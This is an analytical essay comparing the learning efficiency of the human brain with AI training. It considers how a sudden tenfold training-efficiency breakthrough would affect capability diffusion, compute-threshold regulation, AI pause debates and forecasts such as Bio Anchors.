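
*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimated how fast a computer would have to be to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. Carlsmith put most weight on estimates of the arithmetic needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. He found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second plausible, and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough. He gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹.

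A billion seconds is about 32 years, so multiplying a brain's compute per second by a billion gives the compute it would use by about age 32. One can compare that total with two training runs.

| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | Compute in a billion seconds (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-3 | Compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 1/30 | 1/1,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 3 times | 1/10 |
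| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 330 times | 10 times |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 3 million times | 100,000 times |

If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it uses about a tenth of the compute that went into V4 Pro. But plausible estimates run from a thousandth of V4 Pro's compute to ten times as much, and that range is too wide to show whether current training wastes compute.

Carlsmith calls his numbers back-of-the-envelope and stresses that neuroscientists have not agreed on an answer. They are budgets that would probably be enough, so a method that works differently from the brain might need less. A real computer would also need enough memory and fast enough data transfer to keep its arithmetic units busy. The totals in the table count as training compute only if the budget covers the brain's learning as well as its moment-to-moment activity.

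A 32-year-old and V4 Pro also have very different abilities, so the ratios in the table are not compute-equivalent gains.

### Words heard and tokens read

The gap in data looks far larger. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews researchers, assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million words by adulthood. He puts the training text of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the difference close to a millionfold. The difference is that large only near the top of his range. For V4 Pro, which was trained on 33 trillion tokens, the ratio is 165,000.

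Together, the two comparisons suggest that the brain uses much more compute per word than V4 Pro did in training. With 10²⁴ FLOP and 200 million words, the brain would use 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per word, while V4 Pro's training used about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, some 17,000 times less. Much of the brain's activity has nothing to do with words. Still, the brain's advantage seems to lie in sample efficiency, which it may achieve by using more compute.

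Several objections could shrink the data gap. Patel answers some of them, and Gwern answers others in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024).

Patel argues that evolution did not do most of a child's learning in advance, as pretraining would, because the human genome is too small to hold a trained network. Its 3 billion letters fit into about 0.75 gigabytes, and only 1% to 2% of them code for proteins. He puts leading models at roughly 5 trillion weights, which take up 5,000 gigabytes at one byte each. He thinks evolution instead found good settings and loss functions, and that the learning itself happens within a lifetime.

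This reply rebuts the idea of inherited knowledge, but it leaves evolution a large role. Researchers would have to discover good settings and loss functions, and evolution tested its versions on an enormous number of animals. Genes can also supply some skills. Gwern notes that some prey animals can walk within hours of birth, partly because they practiced in the womb.

Patel estimates that counting what a child sees, hears and touches would raise the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. V4 Pro's text would then be 3,300 times a person's experience if that total is 10 billion tokens, and 330 times if it is 100 billion.

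Both writers point out that deaf and blind people are about as intelligent as anyone else, which should be impossible if the volume of sensory input mattered so much. Gwern adds that most of this input is redundant, since someone sitting in a room sees nearly the same scene from one second to the next. These are good reasons not to count raw input. But deaf people can still see, and blind people can still hear and touch, so neither case shows that a child could learn from words alone.

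**Choosing what to learn.** Children can ask questions and explore, while a model in pretraining takes whatever text comes next. In theory, a learner that picks its examples well could improve exponentially faster. Gwern doubts that this explains much of children's advantage, because they often choose badly. They watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game more or less at random. He is equally skeptical that having a body explains it, because training on robot data has not made models better at other tasks.

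Even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do, according to Gwern. A person would therefore never reach a modern model's loss, however much they read, so comparing how much data people and models use doesn't measure their efficiency at the same task. He also lists narrower comparisons in which networks learn about as much as people or animals from the same amount of data. In one, researchers raised chicks in virtual reality and compared their vision with that of a transformer.

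Patel's driving example compares more similar skills. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel estimates that, even counting 16 years of earlier physical experience, the teenager has used 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving cars.

**Breadth.** Gwern writes that even a poor language model of 2024 knew about far more subjects than any living person. If a model knew as much as 1,000 people with different specialties (an invented number), its training text per specialist would be only 165 times what one person hears and reads.

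This may be the best objection, but it doesn't explain why a model that already has broad knowledge still learns new skills slowly. Patel notes that companies hire at least hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt a task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student practices a textbook problem once or twice.

The objections overlap, so dividing the figure of a million by each of them in turn would overcorrect. They still make that figure hard to defend, and a real gap of a few hundred to a few thousand times is easier to believe. That would still be much larger than any efficiency gain researchers have measured since the transformer.

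### Could size alone close the gap?

Larger models learn more from each token, so perhaps networks only need to grow to learn as efficiently as the brain. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between its cells. If each connection corresponds to one weight, the brain is about 20 times larger than the 5-trillion-weight model in Patel's comparison.

Patel uses the Chinchilla formula to argue that they don't. For a model with the best split of compute, the formula's size term, A/N^α, is β/α times as large as its data term, B/D^β. An infinitely large model has no size term at all. Its data term could therefore grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the loss became any worse, which means that it could manage with

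(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

times less text. This is 8.5 with the original constants and about 7 with the corrected ones. Patel rounds the answer to 10.

Developers now train models on much more text than they would under that split, which leaves more to gain from making the models larger. For V4 Pro, which has 49 billion active weights and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, the formula gives a 23-fold saving with the original constants and a 77-fold saving with the corrected ones. The formula may not hold for V4 Pro, but even a 77-fold saving would leave most of the raw 165,000-fold gap.

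The formula also works poorly when text is scarce. It implies that a shortage of text raises the loss of small and large models by the same amount. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models of 72 million to 1.4 billion weights and 100 to 400 million tokens, and found that the shortage hurts large models more. The estimated savings are therefore unreliable, and if anything, size alone would save less than the formula predicts.

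### What the brain can prove

The human brain learns a wide range of skills from a few hundred million words and ordinary experience, so the need for trillions of tokens is a limitation of current methods rather than of learning in general.

The brain proves that a better learning method is possible, but not that researchers are close to finding one. It was just as good a proof in 1949, when the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed the first learning rule for the brain. It also doesn't prove that the brain's method would run efficiently on computer chips. Judging that requires estimates as uncertain as Carlsmith's.

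It also gives no reason to expect the improvement to come in a single step. A factor of 165,000 could come from one discovery, or from about 17 that each doubled sample efficiency. The history of deep networks suggests a possibility between these two. Some fixes helped little until another fix was in place, so the last of several modest discoveries could look like one large jump.

### Gwern's proposal: huge networks, little data, high learning rates

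Gwern suspects the flaw is in how people train networks. A language model can memorize a page of text after reading it once, which almost no person can do. People forget most of what they see but apply what they learn more reliably. He argues that memorizing too much gets in the way of understanding. Training quickly settles on a nearby solution made of memorized facts and useful shortcuts.

His model for a better outcome is grokking, which researchers first described in small networks trained on arithmetic. Such a network soon answers all its training problems correctly but gets almost all new ones wrong. If training continues long enough, it sometimes starts to solve the new problems too. The usual explanation is that memorizing takes large weights, which weight decay keeps shrinking, so the network eventually moves to a simpler solution that actually calculates the answers.

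Gwern wants to provoke this change deliberately, which he calls catapulting. The recipe has three main parts:

- The network has more than 10 trillion weights and possibly more than 100 trillion, so that it has many paths from one solution to another.
- The training text has only about 100 million words, filtered to be as varied as possible, so that memorizing helps little.
- The learning rate rises very high and falls again, many times. The high phases throw the network out of its current solution, and the low phases refine the next one.

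One pass through 100 million tokens with 100 trillion weights would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. A developer could run about 160 passes with the compute used for V4 Pro. Gwern expects that the failed attempts needed to find a schedule that works would use more compute than the successful run. Each step also depends on the one before it, so spreading the work over more chips would speed it up very little.

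He plausibly explains why nobody would have found this already. The network would do badly until late in training, and researchers usually stop runs that look like failures. Common tests consist mostly of ordinary questions, on which memorizing works well. And after Chinchilla, developers lost interest in models that were far too large for their data.

A first experiment could use arithmetic, in which correct answers are easy to generate. It would go as follows:

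1. Select the hardest 0.1% or so of problems, for example those with more digits than any in training, and keep them for testing.
2. Train small models of several sizes, some with the usual recipe and some with a catapulting schedule.
3. Fit a scaling law to each recipe's errors on the hard problems alone.
4. Compare the exponents. If catapulting works, its errors fall more steeply, even if the first few models do worse than the ordinary ones.
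5. Look inside the successful models to check that they contain a real method of arithmetic.

A second test would be to train small image classifiers the same way and see whether they become harder to fool with tiny, deliberate changes to a picture.

Gwern rates his own proposal "unlikely". Part of it agrees with a later finding by Kim and colleagues that oversized models with strong weight decay make better use of scarce text. But the loss in their experiments fell smoothly as the models grew, with no sudden change like the one in grokking. Gwern thinks weight decay alone is probably too weak to cause such a change, so those results don't settle whether his proposal is right.

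### Byrnes's proposal: a different learning method

Steven Byrnes thinks the missing piece is a different kind of learning method, which someone would have to invent rather than find by correcting a setting. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he describes the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as a more or less uniform learning system that starts out random. It has about 100 million repeating units, and nobody knows how they work. The method's description has to fit into the genome, so it can't be very complicated. Yet the same brain design let people farm, do science and build computers, none of which our ancestors needed to do on the savannah.

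He guesses that a computer using such a method could reach human level after training from scratch on about one gaming graphics chip. He estimates that this would take a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. A thousandth of Chinchilla's training compute is 5.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A chip running at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the speed Carlsmith gives for a $10,000 NVIDIA chip, could do that in 67 days.

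This is about 17 times less than the smallest lifetime total in Carlsmith's plausible range. Both can be right, because Carlsmith estimated what would be enough, not the minimum. But Byrnes's figure is an informed guess with no supporting experiment. He says that it rests largely on his opinions about what the brain computes, and that he won't defend it in that essay.

He also addresses the objection that someone would have found such a valuable method by now. He concedes that potentially very profitable breakthroughs are rarely overlooked for long, but names a few that were, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem that remained unsolved despite a $1 million prize. Wheeled suitcases show that people can miss something simple, though no industry was spending billions a year to find them. The Riemann hypothesis is closer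 to the situation in AI, and it also suggests that an answer can stay hidden for generations.

Byrnes expects very fast progress once the new method does anything impressive, with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work between that point and an AI that surpasses people at nearly everything. Though he strongly believes that a simple method is missing, he doesn't claim to know that it is close. His rough guess is that human-level AI will arrive in 5 to 25 years.

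### Results with scarce text

Several groups are already working on sample efficiency, with measurable but much smaller gains. In addition to using stronger weight decay, Kim and colleagues trained several models separately on the same 200 million tokens and averaged their predictions. Together, three models with 300 million weights each did better than they estimated a single, infinitely large model would. One likely reason is that each model learns to rely on different features of the text.

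Projecting to unlimited compute, the researchers estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match their best combination of larger models and averaging. The extra compute is needed mostly for training. When they trained a single 300-million-weight model to imitate eight models of that size, it kept 83% of the benefit.

Q Labs runs an open contest on the same problem. Contestants get 100 million tokens and unlimited time, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. *NanoGPT Slowrun* (Q Labs, March 2026) claimed a tenfold gain in data efficiency. A group of models with 1.8 billion weights each, 18 billion in total, matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens. Q Labs was reporting on its own contest, and the gain would be smaller against a carefully tuned model than against the standard one it used.

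Xu and colleagues show how much an apparent efficiency gain can depend on the baseline. Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens, had seemed better than ordinary models at learning from scarce text. With the usual weight decay, a diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and an ordinary model had a loss of 3.88. With much stronger weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42. Most of the apparent advantage had come from using too little weight decay in the ordinary model.

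They then kept the ordinary design and added a second training task, predicting the next token with some of the earlier ones hidden. This lowered the loss at every size, but only by about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text would.

All these methods use more compute to learn from less text, so their savings are not compute-equivalent gains. A person's 200 million words are only twice the contest's limit, so these experiments are a reasonable place to look for human-like learning. On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold gain covers about a fifth of a 165,000-fold gap.

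### Companies betting on sample efficiency

Investors are now funding more radical attempts. Flapping Airplanes, a research company, wants to train models with far less data and compute. The company estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, and it may replace gradient descent, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. Core Automation, founded by Jerry Tworek, a former senior researcher at OpenAI, aims for models that need 100 times less data.

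In October 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a report that the company had raised $1 billion. Its valuation had quadrupled since January, although it had no product. Another company, Flourish, was reportedly seeking about $500 million for AI modeled on the brain.

High valuations are weak evidence that a breakthrough is near. If success were worth $600 billion (an invented figure), a 1% chance of it would justify a $6 billion valuation. Flapping Airplanes also has the more modest aim of improving the software that runs NVIDIA's chips, which it is rewriting. One of its founders told Bloomberg that even 10% more performance per chip would be extremely valuable. But the investment makes it harder to argue that everyone is neglecting the problem.

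### Why the next jump may be hard to find

Gwern writes that researchers since Hebb have proposed many learning rules in which each connection changes according to local information, as it presumably does in the brain, but that all of them have done worse than backpropagation or at best about as well. He also quotes Hinton's suggestion that GPT-4 may have a much better learning algorithm than people do. This evidence counts against Byrnes more than against Gwern, whose proposal keeps backpropagation.

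Gwern also observes that convolutional networks and transformers have similar scaling exponents, and that the 2017 transformer was still a relevant baseline seven years later. If better designs were easy to find, some should have produced steeper scaling curves. The comparison with the LSTM shows that exponents can differ, at least in small models, but researchers have found few clear examples.

Patel argues that models have improved mainly because companies trained them on more and better data. He notes that Epoch AI estimates open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Rivals can collect a leading model's answers through its public service, but they can't copy its training tricks that way, so he infers that data matters more. The inference is shaky, because rivals can also read papers, hire each other's staff and discover the same tricks themselves. Still, his conclusion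 is consistent with Byrnes's low estimate of the gains from public improvements since 2018.

If both are right, networks have become only slightly better at learning from a given amount of data. That is a reason to doubt that a large jump will come in any particular year, but it also means that recent progress has closed very little of the apparent gap between networks and the brain.

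## What would change, and how fast, if training suddenly became ten times cheaper?

The developer with the most chips could train a considerably stronger model within months, and developers with a tenth of its budget could train one as good as today's best. Running a model would become cheaper only if the new method also made the model smaller or faster.

None of this would require new chips. Researchers use the term "compute overhang" for existing compute that would support much stronger systems once someone finds a missing method.

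### The same chips with a better method

Suppose three developers can afford training runs of 10²⁶, 10²⁵ and 10²⁴ FLOP. The table shows their effective compute after two kinds of breakthrough. One gives a tenfold gain at every scale. The other gives the largest developer a tenfold gain and the smaller developers less, because the gain shrinks by a factor of 2.4 for each tenfold drop in compute, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

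| Training budget (FLOP) | Effective compute, even gain | Effective compute, scale-dependent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 4.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |

If the gain is even, the developer in the middle row can match what only the largest could do before, and the largest can train a model that no one could train before. If we take Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05 as an illustration, the largest developer's loss drops by about 11%. If efficiency normally grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses in his Epoch AI essay, the gain equals a year's progress at once. At the ends of his range, it equals seven months' progress if efficiency normally grows 50-fold a year, or more than three years' progress if it grows twofold.

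The effect on running costs depends on how training gets cheaper. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 98 billion FLOP per generated token. If a new method reached the same loss with a tenth of the text, the model would stay the same size and would still use 98 billion FLOP per token. If the method instead shrank both the model and the text by a factor of 3.2, each token would take 31 billion FLOP.

Even a large cut in training compute may reduce a model's total compute only modestly. In a hypothetical case where a developer expects to use as much compute running a model as training it, a tenfold cut in training compute would reduce the total by only 45%.

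AI chips are also in short supply, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), even though the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. Even four-year-old chips have become more expensive to rent. Developers would therefore have to divide the saved compute between stronger models, more experiments and more users. Still, a tenfold increase in capacity takes almost two years at that rate, while a better method could have the same effect on training much sooner.

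### What has to happen first

A developer would first have to check that the gain holds in large models, since several optimizers that did well in small tests lost some of their advantage in larger ones. The developer would also have to adapt its training software, which can be hard even when the method is sound, as Magic's early failures with larger runs show. It would then have to do the training run, followed by tuning and safety tests. DeepSeek's V3, an earlier model than V4 Pro, took about 54 days to pretrain on 2,048 chips.

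If checking the method took two months, software work one, training two, and tuning and testing one (all invented figures), the stronger model would be ready after six months. A model that merely matched today's best could be ready sooner, because training it would take a tenth of the compute. That smaller run would also be a natural way to check the method.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the developer had already done one of 10²⁷. A developer that uses a larger budget to scale up faces this difficulty, but after an efficiency breakthrough it can keep the run at a size its engineers already know how to manage.

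Better prompts, serving software and reasoning training skip the main run altogether, so those gains can reach existing models in days or weeks.

### Who gains first, and how methods spread

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. More developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer gets better performance for the same money (the performance effect). For example, training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. By then, the largest developers were working on stronger models.

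So the largest developers can keep their lead even as everyone improves. The main exception is a task with a performance ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, where the leader has little room left to improve and others catch up.

A gain that grows with scale widens the largest developer's lead. In the table, that developer starts with ten times as much effective compute as the next and ends with 24 times as much. Smaller laboratories might not notice the method, because if its gain kept shrinking at the same rate as compute decreased, it would do worse than the old method below about 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

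For everyone to gain equally, everyone must also know the method. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Secret methods spread through leaks, staff who change employers, and independent discovery.

Open models can follow closed ones quickly. DeepSeek-R1, the first capable open reasoning model, appeared only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, though it did not fully catch up. The lag can also be longer. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, with Llama-3-405B.

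Open models, whose weights anyone can download, give a rough measure of the delay. Epoch AI first estimated that they trail the best closed models by an average of three months on a scale that combines many tests, and later put the average since January 2026 at four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Second Thoughts estimates that Chinese models, which include many of the leading open ones, trail by about eight months in practice because they do better on tests than in real use.

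These lags depend on more than how fast methods spread. A rival may know a method but lack the chips to use it, or may catch up without knowing it by training on a leading model's answers. Still, the lags suggest that a secret method would give its owner an advantage for months rather than many years.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

The public has already reacted once to an apparent sudden fall in training costs. In December 2024, DeepSeek described V3, a model with 37 billion active weights trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six FLOP per active weight per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours, which cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It said this figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

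On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and reported results close to those of OpenAI's o1. It charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1. A week later, NVIDIA's shares fell 17% in a day, erasing almost $600 billion in market value, a record at the time. Many investors apparently feared that cheaper training would reduce the demand for chips.

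In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei estimated that training efficiency improves fourfold a year and argued that DeepSeek-V3 was roughly on trend. His company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained nine to twelve months before V3, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At a fourfold yearly gain, an equally good model would be about three to four times cheaper by the time of V3. Amodei judged V3 to be weaker than Sonnet by about a factor of two in compute, so a cost about eight times lower than Sonnet's would be normal.

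Amodei was writing about a competitor, in an essay that argued for limits on chip exports to China. The result also depends on the assumed trend. With a threefold yearly gain, the expected cost would be five to six times lower, so an eightfold drop would be slightly ahead of trend. With a tenfold gain, the expected cost would be 11 to 20 times lower, and V3 would be behind trend. Second Thoughts likewise says it is an exaggeration to call Chinese methods unusually efficient, because American laboratories have also been cutting the cost of a given ability tenfold a year.

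DeepSeek's V3 was probably an ordinary year's progress, not a tenfold breakthrough. It looked like a jump because people compared the rental cost of one successful run with American companies' entire budgets. R1 also seems to have had little practical effect at first. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, even claim that nobody used it for economically valuable work.

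The feared fall in demand for chips has not happened so far, and by spring 2026 there were too few chips. Second Thoughts attributes the shortage mainly to AI agents, which can work for hours on a single request. Cheaper training doesn't reduce the demand from agents, and may increase it by making better agents possible.

### Abilities that arrive before the tests

A breakthrough could give a model dangerous abilities before its developer has suitable tests and safeguards. Developers plan their tests around the model they expect to train next, but a tenfold gain could add a year or more of progress to a single run. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may also miss some abilities until after release.

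If other developers follow within four to eight months, governments and companies have only about that long to fix security holes before many more people can use the ability. The leading developer's model could help find those holes. Defense may be much harder in biology, because even a better model may not quickly find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

If training became ten times cheaper, many companies and governments could afford to train a frontier model, but few individuals could. At DeepSeek's reported cost per FLOP, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $170 million, and the breakthrough would cut the cost of the same result to about $17 million. Individuals would more likely get a model that capable from a developer that released the weights, which nobody can take back.

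A tenfold efficiency gain would weaken rules based on training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. After the gain, a developer could train an equally capable model with 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold.

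Ordinary progress has already had this effect. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and its combined scale of ability.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

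Kimi K2.5 almost matched GPT-5 less than six months later, with about a tenth of the compute. Its compute falls below the European threshold, which GPT-4, a far weaker model, exceeds. Some of Kimi's advantage may come from training on text written by stronger models, whose compute isn't included in Kimi's own FLOP count.

Narrow models can fall below the compute threshold without any breakthrough. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. They think similar biological tools could help someone design a weapon.

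The Act addresses part of the problem. It requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, including to account for better algorithms. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as test results, the size and quality of the training data, and the number of users. But the European Parliament and the member states normally have three months to object to a change in the threshold, and can extend this period by another three. By then, other developers might already be using the new method.

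Lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP would also cover models trained with older methods, even though those models would be no more capable than before. No single FLOP threshold separates strong models from weak ones when developers' methods differ greatly in efficiency. A threshold in effective compute would track capability better, but regulators would need to know each developer's methods and agree on a baseline.

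The largest developers will probably spend their whole budget on a stronger model, so a fixed threshold would still cover them. This is useful because they are the most likely to encounter a new danger first. The threshold would miss the developers that follow with smaller budgets.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, counting later tuning as well as the original run. Even GPT-5 falls below that threshold if Epoch AI's speculative estimate of its training compute is right. The law requires a state agency to review its definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

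Company frameworks depend more on what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets "High" and "Critical" levels of ability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity and requires stronger safeguards at each, whatever the training compute. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment when a model's effective compute in risky areas had grown fourfold. A tenfold efficiency gain would exceed that threshold even if actual compute stayed the same. Such rules can catch a sudden jump if the developer tests the model early enough and the tests can detect the new ability.

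Byrnes's hypothetical new learning method would be much harder to regulate. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he expects that tens of thousands of groups worldwide could afford to use it, so knowing what every large data center was running would help governments only slightly. He guesses, without having tested it, that training would take about 17,000 times less compute than the European threshold.

### Would a pause store up a jump?

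In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that leading developers increasingly think progress may have to slow, though no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

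Critics of an AI pause often object that it would create a compute overhang. If a government capped the size of training runs, chips and methods would keep improving, and developers could use all the improvements at once when the cap ended. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* lists this among the reasons few people in a 2023 debate supported a simple six-month pause.

A commenter on the 2023 essay *Against “argument from overhang risk”* estimated the size of the jump after three years. The last column below replaces two of the commenter's rates with slower ones.

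| What grows during the pause | Commenter's estimate | With slower rates |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 64-fold | 2.8-fold (doubling every two years, as Pilz and colleagues report) |
| Efficiency of methods | 64-fold | 27-fold (threefold a year) |
| Spending on the largest run | 8-fold | 8-fold |
| All together | About 33,000-fold | About 600-fold |

The commenter's figure for chips assumes they get four times better every year, which is much faster than the measured trend. But even a 600-fold increase in effective compute is very large. For comparison, GPT-4's training took about 70 times as much actual compute as GPT-3's.

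Both columns assume that the pause does not slow progress, which the essay disputes. With no large training runs to prepare for, companies would order fewer chips, investors would spend less on research, and fewer people would enter the field. The essay also argues that many improvements have to be made one after another, so developers could not make them all at once after the cap ended.

Land speed records show how an overhang can build up. John Cobb set a record of 394 miles per hour in 1947, and nobody officially beat it until 1963. By the end of 1965, drivers of jet-powered cars had raised the record to 600 miles per hour. Jet engines had improved in the meantime because air forces and airlines paid for them. AI companies, by contrast, buy many of the chips they depend on, so a pause in AI would probably slow progress in chips too.

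How much it would slow depends on the kind of pause. A cap on the largest runs would still let companies serve users with existing models, which is driving much of the current shortage, so chipmakers would keep many of their customers. Progress in methods might slow more, because the benefits of some improvements appear only in large runs. If researchers did find such a method under the cap, it would become more valuable as soon as they could use it in a larger run.

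AI Impacts concludes that a cap would lead to rapid progress later only if developers evaded it or it ended suddenly, and they could then catch up with where they would otherwise have been. It expects any catch-up to be incomplete, because developers learn from each large run and use the money from each new model to pay for the next.

The main disagreement about safety is whether a sudden jump would give researchers less time with models just below the dangerous level, from which they may learn most. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* replies that they would lose time only if developers used up the overhang faster than they would have passed through the same stage without a pause. Developers would have to do this within months or perhaps a year, which the essay argues is unlikely because they would need time to check new methods, adapt software and learn to manage much larger runs. A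 breakthrough that works at the current size of run would avoid the last of these delays, so it could leave less time for safety work than the end of a cap would.

Pausing research on methods while companies keep building data centers might be riskier than capping training runs. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* finds that such a pause can greatly increase the maximum speed of later progress if very capable AI is close, partly because the added chips could run more AI systems doing research from the start. The model is deliberately simple, and its result depends on the assumed timing.

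A cap could end gradually to avoid a sudden release. AI Impacts suggests raising the cap over time, or auditing training runs for safety, instead of letting the cap expire. A tenfold efficiency breakthrough during the pause would weaken either kind of limit if the limit were based only on FLOP, because a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would then allow what had previously taken 10²⁷. The government could lower the cap to compensate, but only after learning that the method existed.

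## How should a forecast allow for a sudden breakthrough?

A forecast can treat breakthroughs as rare jumps on top of a steady trend. The forecaster has to estimate how often they occur and how large they are, and lower the steady trend to offset them. In the worked example below, this barely changes the average arrival date but raises the chance of an early arrival from zero to almost one in five. The best-known forecasts of human-level AI have assumed smooth progress.

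### Bio Anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), usually called Bio Anchors, forecasts when developers could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Its author, Ajeya Cotra, worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The report estimates how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods, reduces that amount each year as methods improve, and compares the result with how much compute the richest developer could buy.

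Cotra used six comparisons with biology to estimate the compute. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists them with the weight she gave each. The "horizon" is how much experience a learner needs before it can tell whether a change has helped.

| Comparison | Typical estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| A brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
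| A brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| A brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| A network with as many weights as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| All the brains in evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | | 10% |

She assumed that efficiency would double every two to three years up to a ceiling, which ranged from a 100-fold gain for the first comparison to a 100,000-fold gain for evolution. In her model, transformative AI had an 8% chance of arriving before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

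Cotra distinguished steady improvement from a discovery that would turn an impossible training run into a feasible one. But Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, acknowledged in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that such a discovery could bring AI sooner for reasons her model leaves out. He read the model's result as a rough upper limit on the date, because by the time a developer can afford the brute-force method, somebody will probably have found either that method or a cheaper one.

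### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objected in 2021 that the date of human-level AI depends on three things: how much compute people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much compute the task takes at that level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to plot on a graph. In 1988, Hans Moravec had predicted that supercomputers would reach 10 trillion operations per second by about 2010, and that human-level AI would follow. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

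Yudkowsky also argued that new methods use compute differently. In his view, the people who build human-level AI will use a different training procedure rather than run Cotra's with less compute, and her estimates of model size and training data may not apply to it.

He tested the idea that algorithms become more efficient at a steady rate. If efficiency doubles every two to three years, methods from before the transformer should have matched GPT-2 with about twice its compute. The methods of 2006 should have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. He found both conclusions absurd.

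The history of neural networks supports him. Before researchers solved the vanishing gradient problem, no affordable amount of extra compute would have made the deepest networks work. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer had a 77-fold advantage at 2017 compute levels, which is also far above twofold, though they extrapolated from tiny models.

Yudkowsky's prediction about language models was less accurate. He doubted Karnofsky's upper limit because he suspected that the GPT design would stop improving at roughly the level of a GPT-4, and models have gone well past that. In February 2026, Scott Alexander reviewed the debate in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and found that no new method of the kind Yudkowsky expected had yet appeared. But Alexander gave him credit for the broader argument that AI would come before 2050, either because current methods worked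 quickly or because people would find better ones.

### Why Bio Anchors was too slow

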